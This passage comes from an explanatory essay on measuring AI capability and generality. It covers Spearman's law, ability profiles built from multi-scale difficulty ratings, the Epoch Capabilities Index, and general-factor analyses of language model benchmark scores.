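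Spearman compared mental ability to energy, with each additional unit helping a person less than the one before. Other psychologists proposed that low-ability people have deficits in central processes that limit everything else they do, which makes their scores uniformly low. Without those deficits, a person's scores can vary from one skill to another.

But the pattern may come from the tests. If a test is easy for the abler group, most of them get most items right, which leaves little variation to correlate. Fogarty and Stankov tested this in 1995 by giving harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the other. The law disappeared, and the abler group had the higher correlations. Hernández-Orallo pointed out in a 2018 report that this is expected if individuals are highly general. Their curves are steep, so a test that is too easy for a group produces almost identical scores.

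Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the same pattern in two datasets of machine performance. One came from a 2015 competition in which programs played many different video games. In the other, small programs acted in simple artificial worlds, each a row of cells that changed according to a fixed rule. He grouped the programs by ability and compared how strongly their scores on different tasks were correlated. The law did not appear in either dataset, and there was no clear support for the opposite pattern, in which generality increases with ability.

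The 2021 experiments instead compare each individual's capability with the same individual's generality. Ten of the 13 correlations are positive, and most are close to zero. Only the iris classifiers, under one of their two difficulty measures, show a clear decline in generality as capability rises. These data therefore give little reason to expect more capable systems to be less general or, if we set aside the object recognition result, more general.

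The experiments compare systems that existed at the same time, mostly small programs built for a single kind of test. They can't show a trend over time, such as whether one developer's successive language models become more even or less even. They also don't refute Spearman's law in its original form, which concerns correlations between tests in a group, not the shape of one person's curve.

### Why limited resources favour easy tasks

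There is a theoretical reason to expect capability and generality to rise together. If solving an item takes effort equal to its difficulty, M is the total effort behind a system's successes. Step, Taper and Flat all have a capability of 6, but their successes take 18, 25 and 30 units of effort. With Flat's 30 units, a system that solved the easiest items first would reach a capability of about 7.7.

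In an example from Hernández-Orallo, an agent has 10.5 units of effort to spend on tasks with difficulty above 10. If it learns to solve every task between difficulties 10 and 11, its capability rises by 1. If it spends the same effort on a speciality that covers a tenth of the tasks between 10 and 17.6, its capability rises by only 0.76.

The 2018 report also simulates this with 200 individuals who solve items at random. With no selection, capability and generality are uncorrelated (−0.01). If only the more capable individuals survive, the correlation is 0.08. If the survivors must also use little effort for what they achieve, it rises to 0.62. Excess effort and spread are the same quantity in the formulas, so selecting for low effort is nearly the same as selecting for generality. The simulation therefore illustrates the argument but isn't independent evidence for it.

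The argument rests on the assumption that tasks of every difficulty are equally likely and equally rewarded. Hernández-Orallo accepts that specialisation is worthwhile when the same few problems keep recurring in an environment. The advantage of starting with easy tasks would also vanish if the reward for a task were proportional to its difficulty, because a unit of effort would then earn the same reward anywhere on the scale. If rewards rose faster than difficulty, the best strategy would be to solve the hardest tasks within the agent's resources. Rewards may well rise this way for a company that sells a chess engine or a drug-discovery tool.

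The formula for M also assumes that the resources needed for separate tasks add up, so it can't represent savings from learning that carries over between tasks. In practice, learning to solve one hard chess problem reduces the resources needed for the next, which favours specialists. Skills such as reading or logical reasoning reduce the resources needed for tasks in many domains, which favours generalists.

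A system needs some saving of this kind to be both broad and capable. Hernández-Orallo calculates how much storage a system would need to hold a ready-made solution for every possible task, with difficulty defined as the length in bits of the shortest solution. There are 2^h solutions of length h, so covering everything up to difficulty Ψ takes at least (Ψ − 1) × 2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits. That is about 18,000 bits for a capability of 10 and about 40 million for a capability of 20. A system can't become general at high difficulty by memorising answers, so it has to learn or work out solutions as it needs them.

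The argument applies to a single agent. In a group of fully general agents, the most capable one solves everything that the others can, so the others add nothing. But a group of specialists may together solve more than any one of them can alone. Someone who can send each task to the right system might therefore cover a broad range of tasks with narrow systems.

### When the difficulty rating doesn't fit the system

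Every number in this method depends on the difficulty ratings. Researchers call a rating intrinsic if it uses the item's own properties and extrinsic if it uses other test takers' results. A tester can calculate extrinsic difficulty for almost any benchmark, but the result depends on who else took the test. Adding many copies of one unusual program to the group of test takers can make the items it fails look hard and the items it solves look easy. Intrinsic ratings avoid this problem, but the tester still has to choose which property to measure.

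The results for the iris classifiers changed with the measure of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first rated each flower by how many of its ten nearest neighbours, judged by their measurements, belonged to a different species. With this measure, more capable classifiers tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When the researchers rated the same flowers by how many questions a decision tree needs to classify them, the correlation for the same classifiers was 0.11. The most capable classifier also changed, from a neural network to a linear discriminant.

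Stretching the difficulty scale can reverse a comparison between two systems' capabilities, even if the items stay in the same order. Taper has a capability of 6, and a system that solves everything up to 5.5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5.5. Replacing each difficulty h with √(10h) keeps 0 and 10 where they are but spreads out the easy items. Taper's capability becomes 6.8 and the other system's becomes 7.4. So the ratings must be evenly spaced as well as correctly ordered, with a step from 2 to 3 meaning the same increase in difficulty as a step from 8 to 9.

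The letter series ratings come closest to having such a unit. They use Levin's Kt, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and uses the lowest total among programs that solve the item. Each extra unit roughly doubles the search needed to find the solution. The result depends on a reference machine, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure. But here the complexity is on the axis of the curve, not in the exponent of a weight, so changing the machine shifts each difficulty by at most a constant. Hernández-Orallo considers this more stable, while granting that two machines could still produce very different curves. If the constant is larger than the test's whole range of difficulty, the bound is weak in practice, because the items could end up in any order.

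Tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a machine, and vice versa. Suppose ten items are numbered from easiest to hardest for people, and a machine solves items 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10. On the human ratings its capability is 6 and its γ is 0, the same as for Flat. But if those six items need the least computation, and difficulty is rated by computation instead, the machine solves the six easiest items and fails the four hardest, so its γ is 1.

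Which difficulty ratings to use depends on the purpose. Human ratings suit a person deciding whether to trust a system, because a γ of 0 on them is a warning that the system may fail on a task that looks trivial. The argument about resources concerns what the machine itself uses, so testing it requires ratings of how hard tasks are for the machine. A forecaster who says that machines are becoming more general needs to state which ratings the claim is based on, because generality could rise on one kind and stay the same on the other.

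A low γ is therefore ambiguous. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat a group's average γ as a sign of how well the difficulty measure explains the group's behaviour, and an individual's γ as a property of that individual. The rats' average γ could be low because their memory is uneven, or because the number of odours has little to do with what makes a trial hard for them.

Taking difficulty from the test takers' own results doesn't solve this, because it tends to produce high generality automatically. An item that most systems solve counts as easy, so most systems necessarily do well on easy items. Some methods in the 2021 paper also turn each score into a series of thresholds, such as beating a tenth of the players, then a fifth, and anyone who passes a high threshold on a game has necessarily passed the lower ones. Without the doubtful chess result, the average γ in the table is about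 0.81 for tests with extrinsic difficulty and 0.52 for tests with intrinsic difficulty. The subjects and tests also differ, but the gap is a reason not to compare γ directly between the two kinds of test.

Dhar and colleagues, who adopt the curve and its spread for evaluating language models, tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task. This principle is sensible but doesn't specify whose resources count. A tester can reduce the problem by choosing the ratings before seeing the results, including some items that every system can solve and some that none can, and repeating the calculation with a second difficulty measure. But language models' tasks range from arithmetic to legal drafting, so it is difficult to construct even one measure that works across all of them.

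## Rating the difficulty of tasks across many abilities

Tasks as varied as arithmetic and legal drafting can be rated by scoring each item separately for every ability it requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 difficulty scales, applied them to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and ran 15 language models on the items. They published a later version in *Nature* in 2026 under the same title, with a long supplement of further tests.

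### The scales and their levels

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences, including law and medicine; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
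| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality; volume |

Each scale has a rubric that describes the ability and each level from 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. Level 0 means that the item doesn't need the ability. In a well-known psychology puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to predict where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

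The last two scales cover things that make an item harder without demanding more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised it. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. For example, a model that gets 95% of easy sums right would pass an exercise that requires ten correct sums out of ten only about 60% of the time. Unguessability, scored separately from 0 to 100, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, so a question with four options scores 75.

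The levels should mean the same thing on every scale. An item is at level l if l is the smallest number for which a random group of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can solve it. (The paper uses "highest" instead of "smallest", but any larger group would also pass, so there is no highest number.) Between about 0.3% and 3% of people can solve a level-3 item, and solvers are ten times rarer at each further level.

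This definition would space the levels evenly, as a capability score requires, but the researchers didn't test people on the items. For the knowledge scales, they matched the levels to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and looked at statistics on how many people reach each stage. They then extended the pattern to the other scales as a rule of thumb, so the even spacing is a design goal that they haven't confirmed by measurement.

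### How a model rates the items

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced 289,944 ratings. For each one, it received an item and the rubric for one scale, with instructions to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 0 to 5. Human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce the same number of ratings.

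To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three of them rating each item. If their ratings differed by two or more levels, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise they took a majority vote. They used an agreement index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings are as spread out as random choices. Researchers generally accept anything above 0.7. The index averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's lowest agreement with them on any of the 18 scales was 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences.

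GPT-4o can therefore apply the rubrics about as consistently as people who worked on the study. This doesn't show whether outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. Zhou and colleagues don't treat the human ratings as ground truth, partly because some items were beyond the raters' expertise.

### From ratings to a domain profile

Zhou and colleagues then draw an agent characteristic curve for each model on each scale. Most items need several abilities, so a model might fail a chemistry question because of the arithmetic in it. To limit this, they count an item towards a scale only if none of its other ratings is higher. For example, an item rated 2 for identifying relevant information doesn't count towards that scale if it is rated 3 for attention.

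They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a smooth S-shaped curve, assuming that success falls to zero by level 20. The model's ability on the scale is the area under this curve, as in the capability formula, and is usually close to the level at which the model solves half the items. The model's 18 abilities form its domain profile.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on nearly 3,800 items, of which it solved 62%. Unlike the percentage, the ability score doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard items. It also doesn't depend on the other models in the study.

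### What the benchmarks really required

The 20 benchmarks came from nine published sources. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks that software could grade and on which GPT-4-level models scored below 75%. The ratings show that many of the benchmarks don't measure what their makers intended.

- A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on almost every other ability.
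- Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't show where a model's ability ends.
- Most benchmarks needed no modelling of other minds and no spatial reasoning at all.

Average accuracy on such a benchmark therefore mixes several abilities at several levels of difficulty, even if a chart labels it "logical reasoning." That accuracy could rise because of better reading or more knowledge.

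Much of the items' difficulty had little to do with ability. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues used only the ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability to predict which items each model would solve. These predictions scored 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for predictions from the full set of ratings.

### Model size and reasoning models

Researchers usually draw scaling laws with accuracy or prediction error on the vertical axis, but the profiles let them plot abilities instead. Zhou and colleagues did this for the Llama family, with 1 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion. The Qwen models were distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, meaning that developers trained them on the larger model's output.

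Abilities generally rose with model size, but on nearly every scale the step from the second-largest model to the largest added little. Accuracy over all the items followed the same pattern. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% at 11 billion parameters to 65% at 90 billion, about six percentage points per doubling in size, but only to 68% at 405 billion, less than two points per doubling. The flattening in ability is more interesting because ability has no ceiling, whereas accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%. However, the 90-billion model differs from the 405-billion one in more than size, since it comes from a later release and can also handle images.

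Scores on the knowledge scales depended most on model size, with large models doing well and small and distilled models doing worse. This makes sense if a model has to store facts in its parameters but can work out a proof when it needs one.

Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters solved 70% of all items, slightly more than a Llama model 29 times its size. Small distilled models remained weak in spatial reasoning, which may need both size and long reasoning.

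Zhou and colleagues advise caution about the result for other minds, which rests on only about 300 items. The comparison also doesn't separate training compute from inference compute. Reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The other models were also told to reason step by step, but could write only up to 2,000. Some of the difference may come from the longer answers, but the study doesn't show how much.

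### Predicting success on one item

A profile should predict whether a model will solve a new item, such as this invented one: "A self-employed translator earned €48,000 and spent €6,500 on travel and a laptop. How much income tax does she owe this year?" This item might get a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, because it requires knowledge of tax law, and a 2 for both quantitative reasoning and verbal comprehension.

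The supplement gives a simple formula for the prediction. For each scale, take the model's ability a minus the item's difficulty d, and turn the difference into a probability with

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Then combine the n probabilities with a generalised mean:

S = [(1/n) Σ σ(a − d)^r]^(1/r)

Zhou and colleagues got the best overall results with r = 0.25, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. Their full version covers all 18 scales and adds a term for guessing, which the example leaves out. Here are the predictions for two invented models, Scholar and Calculator, whose abilities have the same average.

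| Scale | Item | Scholar's ability | σ | Calculator's ability | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 4 | 5 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Predicted success | | | 0.73 | | 0.52 |

The formula picks the right model, but 0.52 looks too high for Calculator. It lacks knowledge of the tax law, and its skill at arithmetic doesn't make up for that. If the weakest ability determined the outcome, its chance of success would be 0.12.

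The same problem affects an example in the 2025 paper, in which a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues predict failure because the second ability is too low, but the formula gives 0.57. With more scales, a single low ability has little effect on the result. If 17 scales each give 0.95 and one gives 0.12, the combined prediction is 0.87. The formula still scored 0.76 on the battery of items, perhaps because items in these benchmarks that are hard on one scale are usually hard on others too.

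### Tests on unseen tasks and benchmarks

For their main tests, Zhou and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained one for each language model to predict from an item's 19 ratings whether the model would succeed or fail. A random forest can learn that one missing ability is enough for failure. But it uses the ratings directly, so its results support the scales more than they support the 18-number profile.

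They compared it with two predictors that read the text of the question. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

The first number in each cell below is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen solved item above a randomly chosen failed one. The second is the calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

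| Test items | Ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84; 0.01 | 0.81; 0.03 | 0.84; 0.04 |
| From unseen tasks | 0.81; 0.02 | 0.74; 0.05 | 0.79; 0.08 |
| From unseen benchmarks | 0.75; 0.04 | 0.48; 0.11 | 0.69; 0.12 |

The ratings and the fine-tuned model rank familiar items equally well, but the ratings do better on unseen benchmarks. Once the ratings had been produced, training on them took four seconds per language model, while the fine-tuned predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

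The ratings' advantage over the fine-tuned predictor nearly disappears for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. On unseen benchmarks, predictions from the ratings scored 0.710 for o1 and those from the fine-tuned predictor scored 0.704, compared with 0.826 and 0.740 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard items, which leaves a predictor few failures to learn from. They expect predictions to improve as the battery covers more combinations of difficulty.

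The supplement also includes a much simpler baseline, in which GPT-4o rates each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. Predictions based on this single rating scored about 0.70 on unseen benchmarks, about the same as the fine-tuned model. So most of the improvement over guessing comes from knowing how hard an item is in general, and the other scales add about 0.05. That gain is useful for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task, but it is modest evidence that the benchmarks test 18 separate abilities.

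### Scales that end too early

The rubrics stop at 5+, and the battery has few items at that level. The best models in the study solved a good share of them. On some scales, these models' estimated abilities were above 5, where the curve depends on its assumed shape and on the assumption of zero success at level 20. None of these models is newer than early 2025, and the shortage of hard items is a bigger problem for any stronger model. The shortage also weakens the finding about size, because it could make the largest models look more alike than they are.

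Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, for items rated 5+ on the first. Older ratings would remain valid, and weaker models' measured abilities would barely change because these models would fail the new items anyway. But the levels are defined by groups of people, and a level-10 item needs a group of ten billion, more people than are alive. The scale therefore stops corresponding to real human populations just below level 10, around where superintelligence starts by most definitions. The ratings would become difficult to check long before level 10, since few people could judge whether an item belonged at level 7 or 8.

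### Using a language model to rate language models

GPT-4o rated the items, helped grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested. It was the easiest model to predict, which might just mean that it tends to fail the items it rates as hard. To check this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, another developer's model. GPT-4o was still the most predictable, and the average score on familiar tasks was almost the same. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model agreed less well with the human ratings, at 0.74, and gave somewhat worse predictions.

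The repeat makes it unlikely that the results depend on one model's quirks. But it can't rule out shared errors, because all three models learned from large and probably overlapping collections of text. If all three underrate puzzles that look familiar but contain a twist, their agreement won't reveal the error.

GPT-4o's part in selecting the items is harder to check. Zhou and colleagues removed 16% of the original items because GPT-4o gave them the lowest mark for the correctness of the official answer, for objectivity or for clarity. Before the removal, a human judge checked 50 items whose official answers GPT-4o considered surely wrong. The judge agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about 62%. Some of these official answers may have been correct, and GPT-4o may have marked them wrong because it couldn't solve the questions. If so, the filter removed hard items from a battery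 that already had too few.

### Scales that overlap

Items with high ratings for learning and abstraction usually also had high ratings for logical reasoning and critical thinking, and two of the correlations were above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overlap to the benchmarks and say that someone could write an item that is hard on one scale and easy on the other. Even so, a random forest using only six ratings scored 0.742 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.747 using all 19. They defend the full list by arguing that the most useful ratings differ between model families, so a short list chosen for these models might fail for others.

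Overlap can also make profiles look more even than the models really are, which is a serious flaw for anyone using them to measure generality. An item rated 4 for both attention and knowledge counts towards both curves, so a model with excellent attention that lacks the knowledge will fail the item, lowering its attention score as well as its knowledge score. According to the supplement, the results depend on how the ratings correlate in the battery. Using items that are each difficult on only one or two scales would reduce the problem.

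### Abilities the scales leave out

The study covers only text questions with one checkable answer, so it leaves out vision, hearing, navigation, robotics, long pieces of writing and tasks with several good answers. Zhou and colleagues say that the battery has few items involving interaction or changing circumstances, and they invite others to add scales. An agent that spends hours using software needs to keep track of a plan and recover from its own mistakes, and a profile built from exam questions can't show whether it can do this.

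In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the study, who admits to probably being biased, suggests extending the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Propensity scales would need a different kind of rubric, because the share of people who can solve an item doesn't measure how strongly a situation pushes a model toward deceiving its user.

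## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Zhou and colleagues could build ability profiles because all 15 of their models answered the same items. Researchers estimating a trend over many years have to use less complete data. For most models, they have only a percentage score on each of a few benchmarks, and models from different years have often been tested on different benchmarks.

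A single benchmark can't cover a long period because it separates models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give examples from both ends of the range. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can interpret ambiguous sentences. (If John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to make space, which of the two places is small?)

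Models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months of the benchmarks' release. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that mixing easy and hard questions widens a benchmark's range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the scores noisier. Researchers can instead combine several benchmarks of different difficulty, linking them through the scores of models that have taken more than one.

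### Joining overlapping benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, use this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. The slope α_b is how quickly scores rise with capability, which depends on how much the benchmark's items vary in difficulty. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Zhou and colleagues' prediction formula, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test takers' ability and items' difficulty together, but here whole benchmarks take the place of items.

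To get from a score p back to capability, we reverse the formula:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose a benchmark called Old has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A model called Early scores 27% on it and a model called Middle scores 88%. Early's capability is ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, and Middle's is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, so they are about 3 units apart.

Middle also scores 12% on a harder benchmark, New. If New's slope is also 1, its difficulty must be 4. A third model, Late, scores 73% on New, which gives it a capability of 5. Early and Late are therefore 6 units apart, though they share no benchmark. Neither benchmark alone could have measured this gap, because Late would score about 99% on Old and Early less than 1% on New.

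However, one model tested on both benchmarks isn't enough to find New's slope. If the slope were 2, Middle's 12% would imply that New's difficulty is 3, and Late's capability would be only 3.5. A fourth model tested on both benchmarks would determine the slope. If it scored 95% on Old, it should score about 26% on New with a slope of 1, or 47% with a slope of 2.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

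The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A capability of 0 means that a model's capability equals WinoGrande's difficulty, not that it has no ability. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The gap between Early and Middle in the example is nearly three times as large as the gap between these models.

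### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The ECI's scale differs from the paper's and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this gives each model a range of plausible capabilities, and Epoch reports the average with a 90% interval. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, so every other interval shows the uncertainty in a model's position relative to them.

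Slopes vary widely between benchmarks. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But a model needs to gain only about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ECI is near that difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

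Epoch adjusts the scores before fitting them. It corrects for guessing, so if guessing would earn 25%, a score of 70% becomes 60% (45 of the remaining 75 points). If some of a benchmark's items are faulty, Epoch raises the scores so that the highest achievable one counts as 100%. When a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch uses the best one, so the index doesn't hold inference compute fixed.

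Some of the index's weaknesses come from using whole benchmarks instead of individual items. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, even though no answers had changed. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the formula overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which hardly any model has done well. Because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, adding a benchmark can change the scores of old models.

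Developers may also tune their models for well-known benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences of similar size. The test therefore found no clear sign of tuning, though it might have missed a modest effect.

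The S-shaped curve is an assumption, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about equally well. So it's debatable whether a one-point gain is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

### What the single score leaves out

Ho and colleagues chose a single number to describe each model for simplicity, and don't claim that it describes the model fully. They then checked how well it predicted the benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation.

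The prediction errors vary by developer. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying places from images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. A model that is strong in one area and weak in another can have the same ECI as a model that is equally good at both. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its domain.

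The score also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for everyone who takes it, but tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which adds humans to the scale, therefore also includes a version that measures four skills instead of one.

### The general factor in people and language models

One number predicts many of the models' benchmark scores, but this may not show that the models are general. The same question arises with people. Their scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold, and the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, Spearman's *g*, which typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. They still disagree about whether *g* is a real mental capacity or only a summary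 of the correlations.

The percentage depends partly on the method. Factor analysis counts only the variation that several tests share. Principal component analysis instead looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, including variation found in only one test. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the largest component explains

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

of the variation. For five tests with a correlation of 0.45, this is 56%, while a single factor would explain 45%. The largest component would explain 20% even if the tests were completely uncorrelated.

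Studies of language models have found that a few shared factors underlie scores on different benchmarks, though they disagree about how many. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. Many leaderboards nonetheless implicitly treat each benchmark as a measure of a separate, unrelated ability, according to *AI Cartography* (2026).

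Later studies also found one dominant dimension. They include *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), which tested models in Danish, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Three more appeared in 2026: Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

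| Study | Data | Variation explained by the largest dimension | Further dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | two more, 82% in total |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | one, for knowledge and reading |
| *Danoliteracy* | eight kinds of task in Danish | 75% | none significant |
| Epoch AI | data behind the ECI | about 50% | one, borderline |
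| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | none significant |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | a dataset called WILD | almost 70% | up to two |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | none significant |

The findings of three factors and of one factor conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues labelled their three factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Their method divides shared variation among several factors and lets the factors correlate. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could lie behind all three. Their tasks also included several direct tests of text prediction, which later studies mostly left out. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with barely more models than tasks.

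The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies the work of Zhou and colleagues, attributes the conflicting results partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities. Burnell and colleagues' three factors are still useful because they can move in opposite directions. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). These differences would partly cancel out in a single score.

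In Epoch's analysis, the second component is higher for models that are good at using computers and at long tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Epoch had to fill in missing scores using models with similar results, which could make the data look more regular than they are.

Most of the percentages for language models are higher than those for people. Ilić and Gignac suggest this is partly because machines don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores less noisy. But the average correlation on the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure. Another reason may be that the tests were too alike. None covered spatial ability, and most drew their questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional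 subjects.

Krakauer also found that, on four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release reasoning models. The drop would be an important sign of specialisation if it held up, but the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

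### A common factor without general models

A strong common factor shows that models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, but not that any of the models is general. Here are percentage scores for two invented groups of models on three tests that people find equally hard.

| Model | Translation | Coding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven 1 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Uneven 2 | 70 | 40 | 4 |
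| Uneven 3 | 80 | 50 | 6 |
| Uneven 4 | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| Even 1 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Even 2 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Even 3 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Even 4 | 96 | 96 | 94 |

Among the uneven models, every correlation between tests is 1 and a single component explains all the variation, but the best model scores only 8% on the planning test. The even models all score at least 94% on every test, although the correlations are all 0 and the largest component explains only a third of the variation, the lowest possible share for three tests.

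This happens because a correlation compares each model's score on a test with the group's average on that test. If every model is bad at planning, the average is low too, so the correlation doesn't reflect the shared weakness. Generality, in the sense of succeeding about equally across tasks, is a property of a single system.

The two meanings are easy to confuse because some researchers use "general intelligence" to mean the positive correlations. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal to define AGI by these correlations instead of by a human level of ability, though they avoid the term for their own factor. Krakauer writes that AI models have general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms". By that definition, only the uneven group has general intelligence.

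### Why models' scores rise together

Including both old and new models can by itself produce a strong common factor. If we add to the even group one old model that scores 20% on all three tests, every correlation jumps from 0 to 0.999. Real datasets have the same problem, because old models do much worse than new ones on nearly everything.

In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings on different benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small gap suggests a broad common ability, but Epoch AI warns that some of these benchmarks have results for models released years apart. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a fairer test, though it would leave few models to compare.

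Including copies or close relatives of the same model also distorts the result. With only two models, scores on any two tests where they differ have a correlation of 1 or −1, because two points lie on a straight line. If one model is better at everything, all the correlations are 1. Copying each model a hundred times gives a sample of 200 with the same correlations and a deceptively small margin of error.

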